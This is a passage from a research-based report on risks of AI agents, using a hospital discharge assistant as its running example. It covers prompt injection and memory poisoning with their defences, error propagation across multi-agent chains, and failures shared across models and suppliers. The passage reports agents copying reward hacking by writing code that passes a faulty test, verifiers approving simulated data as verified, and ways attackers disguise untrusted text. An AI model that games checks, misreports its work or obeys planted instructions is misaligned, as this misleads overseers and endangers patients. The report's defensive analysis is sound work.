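1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ

This calculation gives 86% after 10 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200, so some cases were probably much harder to break than others. Safeguards reduced the measured figure to 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a hospital can't assume that a supplier's figure applies to its own tools.

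Most outsiders would have a harder time than the attacker in Google's test, because that attacker received a score after every attempt. Someone who sends a letter to a hospital doesn't see the assistant's tool calls. But if the hospital uses a widely sold product, an attacker may be able to practise on another copy.

Scoring errors can make published rates far too high or too low. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes a scorer that counted any use of the attacker's chosen tool as a success, even with the wrong arguments. It reported a success rate of 21.7% when the true rate was 1.2%. Another fault removed 91% of the hostile texts before they reached the agent but still counted each as a trial, which would make a system look safer than it was. In *INFUSE* (2026), a comparison of many models, a language model judged 19.6% of attack runs successful, while fixed rules gave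 15.4%.

### What each defence guarantees

The expected harm from planted text has three parts:

expected harm = attacks attempted × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Training and filters reduce the second part. Access control, provenance labels and separation mainly reduce the third, and some of the restrictions they impose still work even when the model follows the hostile text.

| Defence | What it can guarantee | What still gets through |
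| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model to resist | Nothing in a particular case; it lowers the rate | Attacks unlike those in training |
| Filtering hostile text | Nothing in a particular case; it lowers the rate | False statements that look ordinary |
| Access control before retrieval | The model can't disclose records the software never gives it | Misuse of records it may read |
| Provenance labels enforced by software | Text from an untrusted source can't authorise a protected action | False statements from a trusted source |
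| Separating reading from acting | Untrusted text can't choose the action | Wrong values in the information passed on |

The guarantees also depend on the software being correct. A blank owner field, like the one that turned private notes into shared memory, would defeat an access rule.

**Filters.** Dash and colleagues tested four existing filters on their memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, detected 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It detected 84% of attacks with visible signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those with weak signs. Another filter, CommandSans, detected 52% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 45% of harmless texts. Retraining the filters or adapting them to memory attacks helped little, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 62%. If the hospital assistant read five outside documents for each of its 200 daily discharges, at these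 rates PromptArmor would raise about 10 false alarms a day and CommandSans about 450.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which studies agents that work with health records, cites a similar finding from earlier research, in which filters largely failed to stop an attack that used plausible reasoning within harmless-looking instructions.

**Access control.** If software limits each search to the patient being discharged, a hostile letter can't make the assistant reveal another patient's diagnosis. The letter could still lead the assistant to send this patient's record to the wrong address, so the software should also restrict where messages can go. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that access rules for retrieval don't protect secrets that developers put in the model's standing instructions. The hospital also needs to control who can add documents to the guideline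 index, because anyone who can add one could plant a false dose.

A provenance label records where a piece of context came from, when, and who could have changed it. A model can ignore a label it reads, so ordinary software has to enforce restrictions based on the label. For example, the software could block a change to a patient's allergy entry when the only source for the change is an outside letter.

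Labels can become unreliable as text moves through the system. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* identifies three ways an attacker can disguise an untrusted origin: having the agent summarize the text, having a trusted tool repeat it, and creating false agreement between sources. It proposes tying an item's authority to its origin. A simple version would give each summary the label of its least trusted source, so a note based on the hospital record and an outside letter would have no more authority than the letter. This is safe but restrictive, because many of the assistant's notes could soon carry the lowest label.

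The system could separate reading from acting. One model, with no tools, could read the outside letter and fill in a fixed form with the medicine, the dose and the date. Software would check that each entry had a permitted value. A second component, which never saw the letter, would use the form to prepare the order. A hidden instruction to cancel an appointment would have no effect, because the form has no field for it. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs that Kurakin and colleagues cite, apply established principles of computer security to agents.

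The form can still contain false information. If the letter falsely claims that a specialist doubled the dose, the new dose may pass every format check, so the hospital would need to confirm the change with the specialist or compare it with another record. Least privilege also helps, since an assistant that can only draft orders can't submit one for the doubled dose.

### The cost of strict separation

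People use an assistant largely because it can read a message and work out what to do. A referral might ask for a scan, mention that the patient can't travel on Tuesdays and request a call to a daughter first. A form with fields for a medicine and a dose loses most of that. Adding enough free-text fields to keep these details can also let hostile text through, which defeats the purpose of the form. The results for Hermes and OpenClaw support this objection for memory, since the more restrictive agent was safer partly because it remembered less.

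The usual reply is that separation need not cover everything. The assistant can read the whole referral and summarize it for a person, while software prevents the text from triggering an order or a payment. Routine requests can go through the form, and staff can handle the rest. If 15% of the hospital's 200 daily discharges involved a request that didn't fit the form, staff would have 30 cases a day.

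This reply is convincing for discharge orders, which have a limited set of fields and serious consequences. It is weaker for open-ended casework, where almost every message needs an unusual response and staff would have to take back most of the work. An organisation doing such casework may have to limit the assistant to giving advice, or let it take only a few reversible actions whose errors the organisation can tolerate.

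### The most exposed services

Services that must read text from the public are the most exposed, because they can't limit their sources to people they trust. Their risks depend on who writes the text and what that person could gain.

Insurance claimants and benefit applicants have an obvious motive to plant false text, because they write the document that determines their payment. The software should take the amount and the eligibility rules from the organisation's records, and treat the claimant's account as evidence to check. Hospital referrals usually come from other professionals, but the hospital doesn't control their computers or the documents patients give them. A compromised clinic could send hostile text under a name the hospital has good reason to trust.

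Court submissions come from parties who want opposite results, and a court can't refuse to read one side's argument because a filter flags it as suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues mention a similar problem in academic publishing, where some authors put instructions in research papers asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. Instructions in a court filing could bias an assistant that summarises both sides' filings. Access limits would not help much, because the assistant could produce a biased summary without taking any other action. A judge or clerk would have to compare the summary with the filings.

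Emergency messages leave the least time for checks. If a service received 1,000 genuine messages a day and its filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would flag 10 messages a day from people who need help. Holding those messages for a security review could be more dangerous than the attack the filter is meant to stop. The service should instead send flagged messages straight to a dispatcher, who can see the original text, and should not let the model close a case or lower its priority on its own.

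## How does one wrong item become a failed service?

One wrong item makes a service fail when later steps build on it and nothing checks it against its source before the system acts. Propagation means that an error passes from one step, store, agent or organisation to the next. An error often gets harder to find as it spreads, because the later steps produce new text that agrees with it.

Suppose the discharge assistant uses a patient's kidney test from last year instead of this morning's, which shows much worse kidney function. Its search then returns the guideline passage on normal doses, and the draft follows that passage exactly. Three of the four steps worked correctly, but the order is wrong. A pharmacist who checks the draft against the passage won't see the error, because the two match.

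### The arithmetic of a chain

An order is free of errors only if all four steps are right. If errors at different steps are independent, the assumed chances multiply:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.995 ≈ 0.936

So about 13 of the 200 daily orders would contain an error if nothing caught it, even though each step is wrong at most 3% of the time.

If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the chance that all succeed is pⁿ. At 99% per step, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps (Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). *GraphFlow* (2026) reports a clinical workflow in which 97.08% of calls to other systems succeeded. If those failures were independent, a task with five calls would succeed about 86% of the time, and one with ten calls about 74%.

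### Why the product can mislead

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin to show how far the product of the steps' success rates can be from the real chance that every step succeeds. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, so the product is 1/4. The real chance that both succeed is 1/2 if they both succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, and 0 if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

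The product overstates failures when errors cluster on the same hard cases and understates them when errors are spread over different cases or arise in the handoffs between steps, according to *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of software that works out value-added tax. With the hospital's figures, if every error fell on the same few difficult patients, 6 orders a day would be wrong, the same number as from the drafting step alone. If no two errors fell on the same patient, 13 would be wrong. The product's estimate is therefore already close to the worst case for those step rates.

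The step rates could be wrong, though. If the hospital tested each step separately with correct inputs, it would miss anything lost or altered between steps, as well as the effect of earlier mistakes on later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, and that asking it to check itself did not fully solve the problem. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), which tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions, more than 75% of the wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer there, even a wrong one.

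Removing old turns from the context helped in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but that works only when later steps don't need the information in those turns. It wouldn't work for a discharge order that depends on an allergy the assistant read about at the start.

Later steps can also correct errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, along chains of two or three models. Each model saw the question and all the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Of the claims the researchers tracked from one model to the next, 35.2% were errors that the next model corrected, 21.3% were errors it preserved, and 7.3% were errors it made worse. Factual accuracy still fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later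 models deleted or wrongly changed some true statements.

Some of that improvement may come from the choice of models. The last step's average score matches Llama-3-70B's to six decimal places, so that model seems to have always come last in the main runs. When the order was varied in a separate comparison, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 to 0.338 in last place, which was still better than its average of 0.418 in first place, so position probably did help. But a model can correct a statement about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, whereas it can't correct the result of this morning's kidney test that way because the result isn't in its training data.

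Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains of a planner, an executor and a critic on multiple-choice questions. Models later in the chain corrected wrong answers at rates between 1.3% and 10.0%, depending on the model and its role, and changed right answers to wrong ones at rates between 0.25% and 1.9%. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better on both measures.

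Checking every step can make very long chains possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in over a million steps without a mistake. It attributes this to dividing the task into small pieces, detecting errors locally and having models vote. Without checks, a system that got each step right 99.999% of the time would have about one chance in 22,000 of completing a million steps without a mistake. Voting helps much less when the models make the same mistakes, as the radiology models often did. The puzzle also has a clear correct move at every step, while a medication order may not have a clear correct answer.

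In a simple model from Wang and colleagues, many more runs avoid irreversible failure when the system can correct its errors. Suppose an error enters a correct run with a 3% chance at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing an irreversible failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid such a failure for 100 steps. A 25% chance per step of correcting an error raises that to about 60%.

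### Where errors enter, and who notices

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (40 of the 95 runs) and invented facts or results (25 runs).

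In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false premise behind it, so the same problem came back. An assistant would repeat this mistake if it kept searching for a different guideline while still relying on last year's kidney test.

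Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

The harness can also introduce a failure. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the run with an error, and in 25 of those 26 the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this by searching the text of the original records, so the finding doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about where a fault began.

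The other figures do depend on such judgements, and Claude, a language model, made them. The researchers had no measure of how well human annotators would agree with it. As a partial check, they compared its results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step in 59% of the 88 runs. The annotation rules also required marking the earliest fault that led to the failure, which pushes the median towards the start of the run.

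All 95 runs in the study had failed, so it can't show how often agents notice contrary evidence and recover. The systems are also older than today's best agents and worked on test problems. In 92 runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about errors that end in a payment or a medication order.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for the finding that errors start early and show late. It covers 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. Half the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by about step 12, but it took until about step 16 for half to show visible evidence of the error. "Past recovery" means that the agent did not recover, not that it couldn't have. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

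### From a wrong figure to an approved report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a pipeline of four agents that wrote financial reports, so that they could follow each error. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned the results into prose, and a Reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the Researcher saw only the previous agent's text, so the Reviewer could not check a figure against the filing.

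The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's output, across 140 questions. They then checked the output of every step with two detectors. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct values, and ordinary software compared the numbers with reference answers and the original text. The table shows the paper's example, a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, alongside the detection rates for all 346 errors.

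| Step | What happens to the figure | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the number matcher found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | Gives the cost as $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | Uses it to calculate an 8.3% rise over the year | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | Describes cost pressure and links it to supply chain problems | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | Approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned | 50.9% | 67.1% |

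After the first step, anyone with the filing can find the error by comparing two numbers. After the second, a checker who sees only "8.3%" has to work out which figures produced it. The Writer then makes the false rise look more plausible by giving a cause for it. The Reviewer's approval adds no evidence, because the Reviewer checked only that the report was internally consistent.

The two detectors together found 97.7% of the errors at the first step, but by the end 23.7% escaped both. Singh and Pawar write that every error was detectable at the first step. That doesn't match their own results, but detection declined whichever figure is used.

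A handoff check tests one step's output before the next step uses it. In a second experiment, the researchers ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, one check at the end, or a check after every handoff. Each check was software that compared numbers with reference values.

| Result | No checks | One final check | Checks at each handoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
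| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The comparison puts the final check at a disadvantage because it could only detect errors, whereas the handoff checks also passed corrections to the next agent. The final check never changed a report, so the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must be due to chance. A final check that could send a report back to the Researcher would probably do better, though it would mean repeating the work.

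The handoff checks also had the advantage of comparing numbers with reference answers. A company that already had those answers would have little need for the pipeline. A hospital can check some items, such as an allergy or a test result, against the patient's record, but it has no comparable reference for a judgement about whether a treatment is suitable.

The quality score fell from 4.44 with a final check to 3.93 with handoff checks. Part of that drop may also be chance, since the first two conditions produced their reports in the same way and still differed by 0.28. Some of it is probably real, because in about a third of the cases it caught, the handoff check removed the wrong number but the next agent did not put the right one in, leaving a gap in the report. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate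 one with a gap. A medication order with a missing dose is safer than one with a wrong dose, as long as someone has to fill in the dose before the order goes out.

The first handoff check found 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three together found 76.9%. The third found only 10.7%, but the earlier checks had already removed most of the errors by then. In the first experiment, which had no such checks, the number matcher found 65.0% in the Writer's prose. Singh and Pawar therefore go too far when they interpret the third check's low rate as a sign that errors are almost unrecoverable once they are in prose.

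The rates may not apply elsewhere because the agents ran on small models and all the errors were numerical, with monetary amounts changed by 15% to 40%. Smaller changes would be harder to notice, and matching numbers would not reveal a missing allergy.

### When agents copy each other's shortcuts

Agents can pick up behaviour from each other, as well as facts. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if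 it wrote code aimed at the faulty test to pass it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. A more controlled experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

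The 44% starting point is far above 7% because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents saw that sentence but no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated. So describing how the automated check works can produce the first cheat without any bad example.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% when it was marked as accepted.

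Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

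It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such behaviour starts in ordinary work.

The hospital could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose its ordering system requires a kidney test result but also accepts "not applicable". One agent enters that when it can't find the result, and the order goes through. If other agents can read accepted orders as examples, they may start doing the same. Each order would pass the automated check with no test result, and the hospital would lose a safeguard that nobody decided to remove.

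Starting with a clean context may limit the spread of cheating. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the copying.

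### Where checks belong and what they need to see

Checks belong where information is about to change form or enter memory, and before any action that is hard to undo. An early check is useful because it can still compare an item directly with its source, but it is not enough on its own. Singh and Pawar planted every error right after the first step, which was bound to make the first check look best. In the hospital example, the drafting step produces the most errors, and a check on the patient's record can't catch a dose that the model later gets wrong.

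| When the check runs | What it compares | What it must be able to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After reading the record | Each value, its date and the patient's identity | The hospital record itself |
| After finding the guideline | The version and the patients it covers | The guideline's dates and the latest test results |
| After drafting the order | The medicine and dose against the guideline, allergies and current medicines | The original passage and record, not the assistant's summary of them |
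| After submitting the order | The patient's active orders against the approved draft | The ordering system, including requests still in progress |

The first check would catch last year's kidney test by finding a newer result in the record. If the third check were the only one, it would also need the record, because last year's test, the passage and the draft are consistent with each other.

Software can make some of these comparisons exactly, but only for written conditions. *Maat* (2026), a system for checking handoffs, can reject only defects that break one of its written rules. A rule that requires a recent kidney test would catch the old result, but catching a passage about the wrong illness would require another rule.

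A second model can look for problems that nobody anticipated, but it needs evidence that the first model did not use. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the neglected evidence would have reached the error in 74% of the 95 runs. A clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, would have reached it in 67%, and checking beliefs against the outside world in 43%. These figures are judgements about past runs, not tests of the controls. The 74% also depends on the reviewer acting on what it read, which the agents in those runs mostly failed to do.

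Access to the original evidence gives the system another route to the truth. Wang and colleagues cite *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), in which Zhou and colleagues planted faults in messages between agents across 29,000 runs. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks because the evidence could reach them by another path, while those in sequences or hierarchies completed only about 3%. The hospital could get some of the same benefit by letting the drafting step read the patient's record directly.

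A check can also do harm by changing correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a step's success rate after an imperfect check:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the success rate without the check, and c is the share of errors that the check flags. The system repairs a share r of those. The check also wrongly flags a share f of correct outputs, and the attempted correction damages a share b of those. Checking helps only if it repairs more than it damages:

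(1 − p)cr > pfb

At a success rate of 0.97, the hospital's drafting step produces about 6 wrong drafts and 194 right ones a day. Suppose a check flags 80% of the wrong drafts and the system repairs 90% of those, which fixes about 4.3. If the check also flags 5% of the right drafts and the system damages 10% of those, the system spoils about 1. The number of wrong drafts then falls from 6 to about 2.7 a day. But if the check flagged 30% of the right drafts, the system would spoil almost 6, more than it fixes.

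When a check fails, the assistant should remove the wrong item and everything derived from it. If the check finds the old kidney test, the assistant should discard the guideline passage and the draft, delete any note it saved from them, and start again from the new result. Replacing the number in the final order is not enough, because the assistant also used the old test to choose the passage. If the assistant can't find a reliable result or the check crashes, the harness should hold the order and pass the case to a pharmacist.

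## What happens when many institutions depend on the same models and sources?

When many institutions depend on the same models and sources, one fault can affect all of them at once. The institutions that would normally notice the error or take on the extra work may then have the same problem. Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

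### Two checks that miss the same errors

In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a model, source or supplier. Suppose a hospital runs two automated checks on its medication orders, and each misses 5% of the wrong ones. If the misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of wrong orders get past both checks. If the checks miss exactly the same orders, 5% get past both, the same as with one check.

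Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The discharge assistant produces about 13 wrong orders a day, or roughly 4,700 a year, so the correlation greatly affects how many get past both checks.

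| Correlation between the misses | Wrong orders both checks miss | Number a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 12 |
| 0.26 (models from different families) | 1.5% | 70 |
| 0.36 (models from the same family) | 2.0% | 92 |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 5% | 235 |

The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models on true and false claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for checks on medication orders, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

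Pairing models from different families made little difference in those tests. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a hospital would gain more by choosing an accurate checker than by choosing one from a different company.

### How often different models make the same mistake

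*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It compared 71 models in pairs on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between the two.

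Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would tend to agree on those too. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what one expects of independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from similar training.

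For a hospital, the cause of a shared error matters less than the result, which is that the error gets past both checks. Newer models still fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Testing models in pairs can therefore make a large group look safer than it is. But an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model, and with only 17 cases, a few such errors would change the result.

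A panel's effective size expresses the same problem as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they provide k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) effective votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of question, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' lower score.

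Institutions that all buy the same model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

When many institutions use the same model, a person rejected by one can be rejected by all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model and the same ranking, the figure would have been 75%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but a suitable person whom the model underrates would gain nothing by applying to another firm that used it. The same would be true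 of someone seeking a loan, or a second medical opinion from a hospital with the same assistant.

### When the supplier fails

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the largest American AI suppliers all had outages (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026). Other software, such as a hospital's harness, uses a model through a connection called an API.

| Company | Services affected | Duration (Pacific Time) | Stated cause |
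| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | About 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | Routing error |
| Anthropic | Claude's website, API and two work tools | Ended by 9:16 a.m. | Infrastructure problem |
| SpaceXAI | Grok's apps and its US APIs | About three and a half hours for some services | Outage at its computing centre in Memphis |

Outages at one company are common, but Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three companies to fail at once. No common cause has been publicly confirmed. A connection is possible, because Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that SpaceXAI had apologised to other "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. In June, Constantin (2026) had reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic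 was renting one of SpaceX's data centres for $1.25 billion a month. These reports don't show that Anthropic's outage began in Memphis, but they do show that a hospital could pay two competing suppliers without knowing that both depend on the same data centre.

Switching to another model from the same supplier may not help either. On 23 November, errors affected Anthropic's whole current range, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, and its API. The errors lasted 78 minutes, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page from the outage tracker IsAIDownNow. Some requests still succeeded, but if the hospital's assistant had stopped completely for that long, about 33 patients would have had to wait, assuming 25 discharges an hour.

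A faulty update can be worse than an outage because the service keeps running. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because it had made the model excessively agreeable. Staff notice at once when an assistant stops working, but they could easily miss that it has become slightly too ready to accept a doctor's mistaken assumption. Every institution using the updated model would have the same problem, so comparing its answers with those at another institution might not expose it.

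### When the source is wrong

Suppose a national body publishes a guideline with a misplaced decimal point in one dose. Hospitals download and index the guideline, and their assistants retrieve the wrong dose and cite it correctly. Using different models would not prevent this, because each would receive the same text. Pharmacists at these hospitals who check the citation will find that the dose matches the guideline, so the check will not reveal the error.

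After the original is corrected, each hospital still has to replace the passage in its index and find any notes that its assistant saved from the old version. A legal database can similarly spread an error to every law firm that subscribes, by marking a repealed provision as current. An error on a public web page is even harder to correct, because other sites may have repeated it in their own words, and a search can then return several pages that seem to confirm each other.

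AI makes such rewriting very cheap. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens to search results as AI-written articles accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 articles per question by combining randomly chosen pages from those ten. The researchers added the articles one at a time and counted how many reached the top ten results under two search methods, one that matched words and one that used a language model to rank the pages.

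| AI-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, word matching | Share of top ten, model ranking | Accuracy of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% with both |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% and 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% and 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% and 70% |

The AI-written articles took more than their share of the top results, but the answers did not get worse, probably partly because the articles were often better than the pages they replaced. A language model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals. An organisation that monitored only accuracy would therefore not notice that most of its evidence now came from one model's rewriting of ten pages.

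In a second test, the researchers added articles with deliberately changed facts. When these articles made up 67% of the pages, they filled 19% of the top ten results with word matching, while the ranking model kept out nearly all of them. The answering model almost never cited them, and accuracy with word matching fell only from 68% to 66%.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, all the rewritten articles came from the original pages, never from other AI-written articles, so it doesn't test the self-reinforcing decline they warn of. The researchers also tailored each article to the question they later asked, which probably helped it rank highly. The study is good evidence that AI-written text can crowd out other sources, but weak evidence that answers will get worse as a result. A hospital that searches only its own guidelines is much less exposed, as long as the people who write them don't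 rely on polluted sources.

### When nobody can do the work by hand

An organisation can fall back on manual work only if it has kept enough staff with the access and practice to do it. Suppose a hospital discharges 200 patients a day and preparing each discharge order by hand takes 15 minutes. That is 50 hours of work, or about seven pharmacists. If the hospital has cut the team to three because the assistant does most of the work, they can prepare only 12 orders an hour, while 25 patients become ready to leave each hour. About 46 patients would be waiting for an order after an outage of three and a half hours, and more than 100 after a full day.

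Staff numbers are only part of the problem. The paper forms may be out of date, or the old ordering screen may no longer exist. Newer pharmacists may never have prepared an order without the assistant, and experienced ones may be out of practice. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organisations can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to use it, but it does not measure how often this happens.

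A hospital with a local fault can borrow staff or send patients elsewhere. But if every hospital in a region uses the same supplier and it fails, they will all need the same few temporary pharmacists at once. So a staffing cut that looks safe to each hospital may be unsafe for the region.

### Are a few good systems safer than many weak ones?

Financial authorities worry that firms will rely on the same AI suppliers and behave alike. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, listed dependence on a small number of suppliers among the main risks in its November 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. It also warned that common models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike, which could amplify a market fall. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns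 in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025, warning that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. Both reports describe possible harms rather than losses that have already occurred.

Sharing a system can also reduce errors, because a widely used system can receive far more testing than a small hospital could pay for, and a fault that one customer finds can be fixed for everyone. Suppose 100 hospitals face an unfamiliar kind of case. If each has its own system with an independent 5% chance of handling it wrongly, then on average five hospitals will get it wrong. If they all share a better system with a 1% chance, the average falls to one. But the hospitals now all get it right or wrong together, with a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

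The hiring simulation gives this argument some support. Firms hired the best-suited applicants when they used each supplier's latest model, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did. Among the arrangements with language models, hiring was worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. The result therefore supports using a few good systems rather than many weak ones, but not a single system chosen without regard to quality.

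Whether institutions should share a model depends on whether simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones. Wrong doses mostly harm each patient separately, so a good system's lower average error rate is a strong reason to share it. Simultaneous failure is much worse for outages and market trading, because no other hospital is left to take the patients and no other trader is left to buy what everyone is selling. A hospital could reasonably use the same well-tested model as its neighbours while keeping its own way to work without it.

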